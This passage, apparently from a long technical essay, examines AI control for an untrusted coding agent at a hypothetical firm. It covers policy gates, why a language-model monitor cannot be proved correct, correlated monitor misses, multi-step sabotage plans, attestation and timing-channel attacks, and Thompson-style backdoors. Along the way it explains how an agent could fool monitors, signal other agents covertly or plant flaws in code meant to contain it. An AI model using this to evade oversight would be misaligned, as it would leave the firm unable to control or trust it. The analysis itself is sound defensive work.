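in every state the system can reach, *N* permits an action if and only if *P* permits it.

A computer can work out what *P* permits but not what *N* permits, because *N* has no exact meaning until somebody supplies one. If the engineer writes that meaning down, the result is another formal policy, which must also be checked against the managers' instruction. If a language model judges whether *N* and *P* agree, its answer is only probably right. So even with better tools, nobody can fully check that the two agree.

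The paper proposes three ways to reduce the problem. The firm can fix a vocabulary in advance, for example a list of the database tables that count as customer data. It can restrict the form of both the instructions and the policies, so that a judge makes fewer mistakes when comparing them. The translator's developer can try to bound how far its output may differ from the instruction, and update the policy as the task changes. All three are open research problems.

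### Partial checks on the rules

Engineers can still catch many mistakes by stating a few simple properties separately from the rules. Tether's policy has 24 rules with long lists of exceptions, but each of its seven proved properties fits in a sentence. A manager who could never review the rules might well notice a mistake in one of those sentences. NVIDIA's boundary works the same way, because the operator can set it once and compare every later proposal with it.

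Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar tool, which also uses Z3, for policies written in Google's Common Expression Language. AI agents now write policies, and Google is concerned that an agent may fit its policy so closely to the available tests that it fails on other inputs. A proof covers all inputs, so fitting the policy to the tests isn't enough to pass. An agent could still satisfy a badly chosen property, for instance by writing a policy that refuses everything, so Google also needs a list of requests that the policy must continue to allow.

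Replaying old work can show where rules are too strict, but it is less useful for finding rules that are too loose, because the record may contain no attacks. Getting the details right also takes people time. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a Linux access-control system, took about five years of effort.

The firm could apply these checks to its rule that an engineer must approve any change to the deployment settings. Suppose the engineer who wrote the gate's rule covered the files a change edits but forgot the files it deletes. A solver searching for an unapproved change to the settings would find one that deletes a settings file, and the engineer could correct the rule before an agent discovered the gap. But suppose the billing program also reads a setting from a spreadsheet that nobody thought of as part of deployment. The property and the rule would both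 omit the spreadsheet, so the proof would succeed and the gate could still merge a change to it without an engineer's approval.

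## Why a monitor that is a language model resists verification

A change to the forgotten spreadsheet breaks none of the gate's rules, so the gate will merge it unless the monitor objects. The firm would like a proof that the monitor works, like the ones it could get for the gate. There is a short argument that it will never have one:

1. To prove that a program works, somebody must first specify exactly what the program should do.
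2. Nobody can specify exactly which changes are sabotage.
3. Therefore nobody can prove that the monitor catches sabotage.

Better provers would not help. The AI model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement to prove, but according to the argument, no such statement exists for the monitor. The conclusion follows from the premises, so it can be false only if one of them is false.

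### Borrowing a specification

The firm could, for example, define success for the monitor as agreement with a panel of its five best engineers. This definition is clear enough for testing, because the panel can vote on each change in the test. But a proof would need a mathematical description of how the panel would vote on every possible change, and nobody has one. The firm could replace the panel with a larger language model, since a model's weights do define a mathematical function. A proof would then show only that the monitor agrees with the larger model, even where the larger model is wrong, so the firm would have to trust the larger model too.

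Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in a similar way in *BEAVER*. Their tool calculates how likely a language model is to give an acceptable answer to a prompt. They observe that harmfulness has "no complete formal specification", so they use a fixed program, called an oracle, to define what is acceptable. The oracle may search for a particular string, analyse code for known weaknesses or query another language model. The tool's guarantees are sound, but only relative to the oracle's definition of acceptable.

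Wadhwa and colleagues also mention that the security of code is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. This is a limited problem for a control protocol, because a gate can refuse any change that it cannot prove safe, though it will sometimes refuse a safe one. Sabotage is harder to verify because there is no definition of it to check a program against, even a simple program. Suppose a change makes the billing program round every total down to a whole cent. That could be a legal requirement, a mistake or a theft, depending on the tax rules, what the managers asked for and where the difference goes.

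### Harms that somebody can specify

The claim that nobody can specify sabotage is true only of sabotage as a whole. The firm can specify many narrower harms, such as a change that contacts a new network address or edits the login page when the task doesn't mention it. It can also use the old program as a standard for the new one. The leap-year fix should affect only invoices dated 29 February, so the firm could require that

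for every invoice *x* not dated 29 February, new(*x*) = old(*x*),

where new(*x*) and old(*x*) are the totals that the two versions calculate. A proof of this would rule out every way of corrupting the other totals, including ways nobody had thought of, without any definition of sabotage. It would say nothing about the invoices that are dated 29 February, or about anything the program does besides calculating totals.

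But once the firm has written down such a property, checking it no longer requires a language model. A prover or a rule in the gate can do that with better evidence. The check for each harm that somebody manages to specify can move from the monitor to the gate, which leaves the monitor with the harms nobody has specified. So the argument is sound for that remainder, which is not small. In both benchmarks used for Tether, more than a fifth of the runs that Sistla and colleagues could replay required somebody to judge what the agent had written.

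### What neural-network verification proves

A monitor is also a neural network, and researchers do prove theorems about neural networks. Most of these theorems concern local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not alter the output. For an image *x*₀ and a small number ε, the property is:

for every image *x* with |*x*ᵢ − *x*₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel *i*, the network gives *x* the same label as *x*₀.

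This definition avoids the specification problem by comparing the network's outputs with each other, so nobody has to define what a cat looks like. But it doesn't require the label to be right, so a monitor that called every change harmless would count as perfectly robust.

The tools work by calculating ranges. Suppose two inputs, *x* and *y*, can each be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Then *x* − *y* is between −0.2 and 0.2, and a neuron that computes max(0, *x* − *y*) gives a value between 0 and 0.2. The tools calculate ranges this way through every layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for any other, they have proved the property.

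Simple ranges soon become too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. If a later neuron subtracts the first neuron's output from that same output, the result is always 0, but range arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. Better tools use linear formulas instead of ranges. When these are also too loose, the tool splits the problem into one case where a neuron's output is zero and another where it is positive. Splitting *n* neurons this way can produce 2ⁿ cases, which makes large networks difficult to verify.

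Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties tested on this network, which allowed small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image.

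Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's two image transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers made them shallow and narrow. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, with 100 seconds for each. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200. That claim is hard to check because the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had already removed any images for which they found one.

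So the firm would have to trust the verification tool, whereas it would not have to trust the author of a Lean proof. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the competition, in two months. If these tools produced proofs that a small independent program could check, it wouldn't matter who or what had written the tools. Ladner and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

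### The distance to a monitor's task

The benchmark closest to a monitor's job, safeNLP, involves classifying sentences. In one of its two collections, the task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. The property to prove is that a network with about 4,000 parameters gives the right label to every point in the smallest box that contains all versions of a sentence. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. A proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and the language model that produces the numbers is unverified.

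If the firm's monitor had 70 billion parameters, the size of the largest model that Wadhwa and colleagues tested, it would be about 500 times as large as VGGNet-16 and 900,000 times as large as the competition's transformers. Verification tools may improve enough to handle a model that large. The difference between the properties is a more serious problem. An image classifier should give the same answer after a small change to a pixel, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat. But the firm sometimes needs the monitor's answer to change after a small edit to a program, because that edit can turn a correct payment into a theft.

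*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies outputs of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, while the numbers that represent the words vary. They vary by only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of one token (a word or piece of a word) with another, so the certified region contains no text except the original. The results across several layers also rely on an error estimate from samples, enlarged by a safety factor, but a strict proof would need a proved limit.

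Verifying a monitor requires a guarantee that covers every text it might read. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains why checking the texts one by one is infeasible. The number of texts grows exponentially with their length, and in the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers has to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁰ possible texts of 400 tokens. A verifier that looks inside the model could in principle do better. Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, a simpler kind of machine that is easier to analyse. But their translation covers only a one-layer transformer, and it starts from a table of outputs for every string up to a chosen length, which also grows exponentially with that length.

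BEAVER handles much larger models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, because it analyzes one prompt at a time. It builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and queries the oracle about each complete answer. Suppose that, for a prompt containing a particular change, answers with a total probability of 0.90 flag the change, answers with a total probability of 0.04 clear it, and the rest are unexplored. The monitor then flags this change with a probability between 0.90 and 0.96. The firm could stop the search at any time and still have correct bounds, but they would guarantee nothing about the next change, even if it differed by only one line.

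### What a clean test record supports

Without a proof, the firm can test the monitor on harmful changes and count the misses. Suppose it misses a fraction *p* of them. The chance that it catches all of *n* independently chosen changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.1%. A single miss would raise it to about 0.16%.

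Stronger reliability claims require many more trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that claim would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Their earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), argued that engineers often cannot meet such requirements, and more often cannot demonstrate that they have met them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

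A clean record is also weaker evidence about future performance than it appears. If every value of *p* was equally likely before the tests, then after *n* clean trials the chance that the next *n* are also clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is barely more than one half when *n* is large. A firm whose monitor caught all 3,000 test attacks would have a roughly even chance of at least one miss in the next 3,000 similar attacks.

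The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers produce 3,000 harmful changes by varying 30 ideas, and the monitor's success depends mainly on the idea, they have closer to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. The bound also applies only to the version tested, so it may not hold after the firm updates the monitor or rewrites its instructions.

### When the adversary chooses the cases

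The bound describes the average miss rate over changes chosen the same way as the test cases. An agent that wants to sabotage the billing program will not choose its changes that way. Suppose the monitor always misses a certain kind of change, which accounts for one in a million changes in the test distribution. The chance that 3,000 trials include even one such change is about 0.3%. The bound of 0.1% would be correct as an average, but an agent that knew the weakness would succeed every time.

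If *m*(*x*) is the chance that the monitor misses change *x*, testing estimates the average of *m*(*x*) over the test cases. If the agent can find the monitor's worst case, the firm needs a bound on the maximum of *m*(*x*), which can be 1 even when the average is tiny. This difference matters in practice because researchers have repeatedly misled language-model monitors.

The firm can do better by having skilled people or another AI model design the attacks. The results then measure how well the monitor withstands those testers, given the time and information they had. This is useful if the untrusted model is no better than the testers at designing attacks, but the firm would have to judge the model's abilities to know that, and judge again for every new model.

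### Probabilistic parts in the trusted base

Christodorescu and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on a language model for enforcement. First, an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a checker gets wrong when it is right 99% of the time. Second, nobody can prove that the model will always apply a policy correctly. Third, because the model represents text internally as continuous numbers, attackers can efficiently search for inputs that look harmless but produce the wrong decision.

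*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* extends the argument to learned filters meant to protect a model from hostile instructions. If a filter separates instructions from data only by examining the text, an attacker who controls some of the text can imitate whatever the filter looks for. The paper presents a theorem, with a short proof sketch, that some text will fool such a filter with a probability above zero. That probability could be one in a trillion, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't estimate the risk.

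A trusted part can be probabilistic if the adversary has no influence over the probability. In cryptography, an attacker might guess a secret key, but each guess at a random 128-bit key succeeds with a probability of only 2⁻¹²⁸, however clever the attacker is. The firm's random check of one change in fifty works in the same way, because an agent that cannot predict which changes will be checked cannot make any of its own less likely to be chosen. A monitor that is a language model fails this condition because its chance of a mistake depends on text that the agent writes.

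Making the monitor deterministic would not solve the verification problem. The same input would always produce the same score, so a harmful change that got past the monitor once would get past it every time. The policy gate is easier to trust because its rules are simple enough for engineers to analyse every case.

### Why several monitors fail together

If one monitor misses too much, the firm could use three and block a change when any of them flags it. If each independently missed 20% of harmful changes, only 0.8% would get past all three. Engineers hoped for a similar benefit from N-version programming, which they proposed in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Cost kept the method mostly within safety-critical industries, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports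 that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models can write extra versions cheaply.

Multiversion programming improves reliability as much as its supporters hoped only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of one program, all prepared separately. Each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers must use the method with care. Some supporters replied that stricter development procedures would keep failures independent. Even if they were right, a designer would still have to show that a particular set of versions failed independently.

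Programs can fail on the same inputs even when their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of ordinary harmful changes and 50% of difficult ones, and one change in twenty is difficult. For any given change, whether one monitor misses it has no effect on whether the other does.

- Each monitor's overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.45%.
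- If the overall misses were independent, both would miss 0.0345², or 0.12%.
- In fact both miss 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 1.26%, about ten times as many.

In general, if a change *x* has a chance *m*(*x*) of getting past each monitor, the chance that both miss is the average of *m*(*x*)², which equals the square of the average plus the variance of *m*(*x*). The second monitor therefore adds less when the changes vary more in difficulty. An agent that deliberately wrote difficult changes would get past both a quarter of the time. Monitors built on different language models may have been trained on much of the same text, so the firm should measure how often they miss the same attacks before treating them as separate protection.

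### Harmful plans with several steps

A more hopeful reply is that a monitor may not need to be perfect. Stealing the firm's source code might require the agent to find a password, copy the repository, disguise the copy, open a connection and send the data. If the monitor catches each step with a probability of 80%, and its mistakes are independent, the whole plan succeeds only if it misses all five:

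0.2⁵ = 0.00032.

So the monitor catches 99.97% of such plans. This is a good reason to monitor every action and not only the final merge, but the calculation depends heavily on independence. The following table keeps the average catch rate per step at 80% and changes only how the misses are distributed:

| How the misses are distributed | Five-step plans caught |
|---|---|
| Independently across all steps | 99.97% |
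| One plan in ten goes unnoticed at every step; misses in the others are independent | 90% |
| One plan in five goes unnoticed at every step; the monitor catches every step of the others | 80% |

About 300 times as many plans succeed in the middle row as in the first. The monitor's misses are likely to be correlated in this way, because the same monitor reads every step with the same instructions. If it accepts a false explanation at the start, such as that the agent is making a backup, it will accept the later steps as reasonable too. An agent that could tell which plans the monitor would miss would always choose one of them.

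The monitor also has fewer chances to catch a plan that does damage in fewer steps. If the third step does serious harm, the monitor has only three chances, and 0.8% of plans would get through if its mistakes were independent. If the damage takes only a single bad merge, the monitor has one chance to catch it.

The firm also has to stop the agent when the monitor raises an alarm. If the agent can try again after a refusal, repetition helps the agent instead. An action that the monitor catches 80% of the time has an 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts.

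Stopping at every alarm, however, would often interrupt long, harmless tasks, because false alarms accumulate. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported for its command classifier, a harmless task with 100 commands would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent. The firm could send alarms to an engineer instead, but the result would then also depend on the engineer's judgement.

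### What the firm can verify around the monitor

Although the firm cannot prove that the monitor's judgement is right, it can verify a good deal about how the protocol uses that judgement.

The firm can check which model is running. If it runs the monitor on its own computers, it can compare a cryptographic hash of the weights with a recorded value before loading them. If an outside company runs the monitor, that company could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. *NanoZK* (2026) describes such a system and projects that, for a model with 12 layers and the width of GPT-2 small, checking one proof would take about six minutes, or 30 seconds with the work divided among 12 threads. That might be acceptable for a rare, important merge, but the firm would probably want a much larger monitor. Even if a valid proof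 showed that the chosen monitor gave an answer, the answer could still be wrong.

The gate can also control what the monitor reads by assembling the input itself from the exact change and from logs that the agent did not write. It can refuse a change that is too long for the monitor to read in full. Ordinary code can also mark where the agent's text begins and ends, and prevent that text from containing a false end marker. Engineers could prove that this code works, but not that the monitor will treat everything between the markers as evidence and ignore any instructions there.

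The monitor's output can be limited to a whole number from 0 to 100, with a small parser that rejects everything else. If the monitor also has no tools or network connection, the worst it could do to a change, even when fully manipulated, is give it a wrong score. Its scores could still leak secrets from the code, but each could carry less than seven bits. The monitor therefore needs to be trusted only to screen changes.

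Finally, the gate can fail closed when the score is missing, late or malformed. The firm could combine these requirements into one property and prove it of the gate's code:

the gate merges a change *c* without an engineer's approval only if it holds a record (H(*w*), H(*x*), *s*) in which *s* is below the threshold.

Here H is a hash function, *w* the approved monitor's weights, *x* the complete input, including *c*, and *s* the score. If the software producing the records is also correct, the property guarantees that the approved monitor read every automatically merged change and gave it a low score. There is no proof that a change with a low score is harmless.

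### Guards for classified documents

Military computer systems have long had a similar problem. People working on a secret network sometimes need to send a less sensitive document to a less secure network, although the usual rule forbids this. From the 1970s onwards, engineers built programs called guards to control these exceptions. A guard must be trusted because its mistakes can release secrets, but no program could reliably decide whether a paragraph of ordinary prose revealed one.

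Guard designers dealt with this by dividing the work between automatic checks and human review. The guard could check each field of a fixed-format message, such as a position report, against exact rules. Free text usually went to a human reviewer, sometimes after the guard had searched it for forbidden words. Engineers could then concentrate on verifying that nothing crossed without a release decision, and that the document that crossed was the one the reviewer had seen. Rushby's censor, which checked packet headers, was an automatic guard.

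The firm can divide its changes in the same way. An update to an approved library needs only a name, a version number and a fingerprint, so the gate can check the whole request by rules. A change to the billing code is more like free text and needs the monitor, an engineer or both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends small, purpose-built enforcement parts for a similar reason: they give an attacker less to exploit.

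The monitor has a harder job than the guard's reviewer in one respect. The reviewer mostly read documents by colleagues who were allowed to know the secrets and didn't want to reveal them, although hostile software might have hidden something in the text. The monitor's safety case has to allow for an author that is trying to deceive the monitor with every line. The monitor also reads far more than any reviewer could, so an agent that finds one way to deceive it can reuse that method on every later change until somebody notices.

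## The hardware, build tools and people that remain trusted

Even if the firm proves its policy gate correct and runs it beside a well-tested monitor, the gate still runs on a processor that nobody at the firm designed, from a binary that a compiler produced and an administrator can replace. Every control protocol depends on hardware, build tools and people, whether or not its designers list them, and the evidence that these can be trusted is usually weaker than the evidence that the gate is correct.

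### Timing channels

Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, small memories much faster than main memory. When two programs take turns on a processor, each changes what the caches hold, so one can learn something about the other by measuring how long its own work takes. This timing channel can exist even if the programs share no memory and the kernel enforces its access rules perfectly.

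An agent could use a timing channel to learn part of a key from a credential broker on the same processor. Two agents that the design keeps apart could also use one to exchange messages. The diagram in Alhindi's check of a whole team of agents would lack an arrow for that exchange.

The confidentiality theorem for seL4 doesn't rule out leaks through timing, because its model of the machine omits how caches affect speed. Two states that differ only in how fast a component's next step will run are identical in the model. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) lists the abstract treatment of caches among the proofs' current limits.

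The usual interface between hardware and software specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes. Proofs about timing therefore need a new kind of guarantee about the processor. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor design satisfies such a guarantee. For example, the guarantee might be that timing reveals only the addresses a program uses, the conditions it branches on, and the inputs to instructions whose speed varies. Programmers can then avoid using secrets in any of these.

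### What time protection requires of a processor

Time protection is a way for the kernel itself to close timing channels. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, sets out what it requires. Whenever the kernel switches from one program to another, it must deal with every part of the processor whose contents could affect speed, in one of two ways:

- Partition it. Each program gets its own share, which the other cannot affect. This works for the large caches outside the processor core.
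- Flush it and wait. The kernel resets the contents, then waits until a fixed time before it starts the next program. Without the wait, the length of the switch could itself reveal something. If a switch can take up to 50 microseconds, the next program always starts after 50, even if everything was ready after 20.

The small caches and predictors inside the core cannot be partitioned, so the processor must provide a way to flush them. The x86 and Arm processors that researchers tested had no instruction for flushing many of these parts, and some could not be turned off either, so some timing channels were impossible to close. Cheshire, an open RISC-V platform from ETH Zürich, now has an instruction that flushes everything inside the core and waits until a set time. It also has a large cache that software can divide and flush in sections.

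The proof that seL4 enforces time protection is unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), presented at the seL4 summit in September, describes its progress. The team first tried adding a record of every memory address the kernel touches to the abstract specification. This broke many existing proofs, which relied on certain steps changing nothing, because the new record changed at those steps. After the team had made some repairs, more than 685 breakages remained.

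The new approach instead uses the invariant that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. Sison reports that this removed the main cause of the breakages. The proof of the invariant for the abstract specification was still in progress in September 2026, and the team has not yet extended the full property to the C code.

Shared memory meant to carry data only from a program to an agent can also leak information back, because the agent's reads can change the cache in a way the program can detect. Copying the data between separate buffers closes this channel but adds about 19–34% overhead for each page of memory. The team is now building a version that uses Cheshire's divisible cache.

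Until this work is finished, the firm could run its credential broker on a different computer from the agent, so that the two share no caches. The agent could still measure how long the broker takes to reply.

### What attestation establishes

If the firm rents its servers, the cloud operator can normally read and change the memory of any virtual machine on them. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a processor feature that protects a computation from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts a whole virtual machine with a key that the operator's software never receives.

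Remote attestation lets the firm check what is running inside the virtual machine. When the machine starts, a security processor on the chip computes a measurement, which is a hash of the machine's initial contents, and later signs a report that includes it. The firm checks that the signature traces back to AMD and that the measurement matches the one expected for its own gate.

A valid attestation report is supposed to mean that a genuine AMD chip started exactly this software. But as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP*, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A gate with a backdoor therefore gets a valid report too. A TEE also cannot keep the gate running, because the operator can stop the virtual machine at any time.

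The chip maker's hardware, firmware and signing keys must all be trusted. So must whoever houses the machine, because physical attacks can defeat the protection. Asad and colleagues point out that the company housing the machine usually also runs the untrusted software, so the design requires trusting that company with the hardware but not with the software. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chip makers have accepted weaker physical protection in exchange for speed.

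Attestation works best for establishing which program ran. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes running a language-model monitor in a TEE under a plan that an AI laboratory and its customer have both signed. The customer can then check that the laboratory's monitor stays within the agreed scope. The attestation doesn't show either party whether the monitor's judgements are right.

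Attacks published in 2026 have cast doubt on even the basic claim that a valid report identifies the software:

- *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD servers that can forge valid reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, on the one processor they tested. The attacker must control the host's hypervisor and start-up firmware, but AMD's design is meant to withstand exactly that. AMD planned to send server makers a firmware fix in December.
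- Skyfall, published the same week, uses a timing flaw to read secrets from protected machines. In a test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key.
- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, undermined protected machines on both Intel and AMD processors with a device whose parts cost $159. An attacker needs one brief visit to install it. On Intel's system, they could also forge reports.

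Physical attacks are hard to fix. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, a physical attack from 2025. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a proper fix for such attacks requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, and considers it unrealistic to wait for them. The customer therefore needs to know who guards the machine, but an ordinary attestation report doesn't show this. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine.

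Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, proposes that each organisation sign a certificate for every chip it manages. A customer would compare the chip's identifier in the certificate with the one in the report, which adds about five milliseconds. The customer would still have to trust the organisation to guard its machines and to cancel the certificates for any machines it sells.

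*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, concludes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications but still provides significant defence in depth. This seems right for a control protocol. A sandboxed agent starts with no control over the host, so it would have to take over the host and then defeat the TEE. An attack would therefore need two failures instead of one, though the second adds little protection if an attack like Mior makes it almost certain.

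### Very small devices beside large machines

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a system that doesn't rely on any one chip that everybody has to trust. The system is for rival states that have agreed to limit AI and want to check each other's data centres. Neither side can trust the other's chips, and inspecting them may not help, because researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip in ways that even an electron microscope would hardly reveal.

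The proposal separates heavy computing from the few simple operations that security depends on. Very small devices hash data, compare results and control what gets out, while large, fast machines do the rest without being trusted. Suppose an inspector wants to check that an AI model really produced the outputs its operator claims:

1. A small device on the network cable hashes all the traffic that leaves the operator's servers, and the inspector keeps the hashes.
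2. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the original data to a sealed checking room inside the data centre.
3. In that room, a small trusted device passes the recorded inputs to a large untrusted machine, but holds back the claimed output.
4. The large machine repeats the computation, and the small device compares the result with the claim.

The large machine cannot copy the expected answer because it never receives it. At least three sets of equipment, built from different supply chains, do the same check, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. The parts that both states must inspect are simple optical components, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light into two copies.

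The paper is a draft that asks experts to find its mistakes, and nobody has built the whole system. The check also requires the large machine to reproduce the original computation exactly, which takes special care with AI models.

Two of its assumptions don't carry over to the firm. Random checks deter a state that fears being caught, but the prospect of discovery next week may not deter an agent that needs only one bad merge. And repeating a computation shows only that a particular model wrote a particular change, but the change may still be harmful.

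The firm could still borrow the division of labour by keeping its release-signing key in a small device that only compares hashes and signs. Two separate computers would each build the software from the approved source code, and the device would sign the release only if the hashes of the two resulting files matched. Neither computer could then tamper with a release alone, so the firm would need to trust only that at least one of them had not been compromised. It would still have to trust the device, but the device's job is simple enough for engineers to examine thoroughly.

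### Thompson's compiler

Two matching files don't prove that the program does what its source code says, because both computers may use the same bad compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into a binary that a processor can run, and most compilers are themselves compiled programs. Thompson's argument goes like this:

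1. Somebody adds a rule to a compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the login program, it inserts a secret password.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so the attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both rules into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the binary, and deletes both rules from the source code.

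The source code is now clean, but every compiler built with the bad binary inherits the rules, and reading the source of the compiler or the login program does not reveal them. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code.

A compiler like this could add an exception to the firm's gate even if the gate's source code had been proved correct. The seL4 configurations with a proof that covers the compiled binary are protected against this, but most other verified programs have no such proof.

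### Three ways to check a compiler

David A. Wheeler developed an answer called diverse double-compiling. Let *s* be the compiler's source code, A the suspect binary, and T a different compiler that can also translate *s*. Write T(*s*) for the binary that T produces from *s*. The test has three steps:

1. Use T to build X = T(*s*). X and A contain different instructions, because T translates differently, but both are supposed to do what *s* says.
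2. Use X to build Y = X(*s*), and use A to build A(*s*).
3. Compare Y with A(*s*), bit by bit.

If X and A do the same thing, they must produce the same file from the same input. If A contains Thompson's hidden rules, it copies them into A(*s*), but Y doesn't have them, so the files differ. An attacker could pass the test only by planting a matching trap in T. The firm can therefore use an old or slow compiler as T, provided it translates *s* correctly. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC, a widely used C compiler, in 2009.

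The comparison needs reproducible builds, in which the same source code, tools and settings always produce an identical file. Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible, because the compiler records the date or a folder name, or the computer lists files in a different order. With reproducible builds, independent people can build a program themselves and compare hashes, so nobody has to trust a single build server.

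Attestation depends on this too, because a measurement identifies a binary, whereas people review source code. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to match the two for 115 programs that run in TEEs. Only 27 came with both source code and a measurement or binary to compare it with. The researchers could reproduce ten, three of them only with information the developers had not published, which left 91% of the programs unreproduced. Only one of twelve developers they interviewed said reproducibility was a priority. For most of these programs, a customer can confirm that the expected binary is running but cannot confirm what it was built from.

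Bootstrapping avoids starting from an existing compiler. The builder starts with a program small enough to check by hand, uses it to build a slightly more capable one, and so on. In 2023, the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, announced that they had traced more than 22,000 packages back to a 357-byte seed program. The seed does little more than turn hexadecimal digits into a binary file. Later stages build an assembler, a simple C compiler and eventually GCC.

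A person can check 357 bytes in an afternoon, but the source code for the later stages is much longer and also needs review. The Guix build runs on an existing Linux kernel, and an existing program directs the build. Either could interfere with it.

### When an AI model writes the trusted parts

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so the untrusted model, or one like it, may write the gate, sandbox software and build scripts meant to limit what it does. If nothing else checks that code, the model is again part of the trusted base for every property that depends on the code.

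Thompson's problem was a binary that didn't match honest source code. Here the source code itself may be dishonest, so the answers to Thompson solve only part of the problem:

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling and bootstrapping | a compiler that secretly changes programs | a backdoor in the source code |
| Reproducible builds | tampering on one build computer | a backdoor in the source code |
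| Formal proof | any code that violates the specification | a bad specification, or behaviour it leaves out, such as timing |
| Review by people | visible backdoors and mistakes in short programs | subtle flaws, and most flaws in very long programs |
| A second version by a different model | faults that only one version has | faults that both versions share |

A proof that code meets its specification is the strongest safeguard because it holds no matter who wrote the code, provided people write the specification or read it carefully. Where no proof exists, somebody has to read the code line by line. Models can write code far faster than people can review it, which gives engineers a new reason to keep the trusted parts small.

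The firm can also control how code reaches the trusted parts. An agent may propose a change to the gate, but it should have no access to the computers that build, sign and install the gate. The firm already sends an engineer any change to the build and deployment settings, and it should do the same with changes to the gate's code and the sandbox software.

A compiler binary from 2015 cannot contain a trap that a model wrote in 2026, so it makes a good trusted compiler (T) for diverse double-compiling, if the firm has a reliable copy. It may not be able to compile newer source code, but the firm could use it to build an intermediate compiler that can.

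No similar test exists for models. A model that helps build its successor is much like Thompson's compiler, because it could pass on something that nobody can see in the code. Diverse double-compiling works because two correct builds give identical files, but training a model twice usually gives different weights, and there is no readable specification of what the weights should do.

### Why people approve almost everything

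People review the code, write the rules and hold the keys, and no proof can show that they will do these jobs correctly. The best evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from Claude Code, which originally asked the user to approve each write, command or network request. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew.

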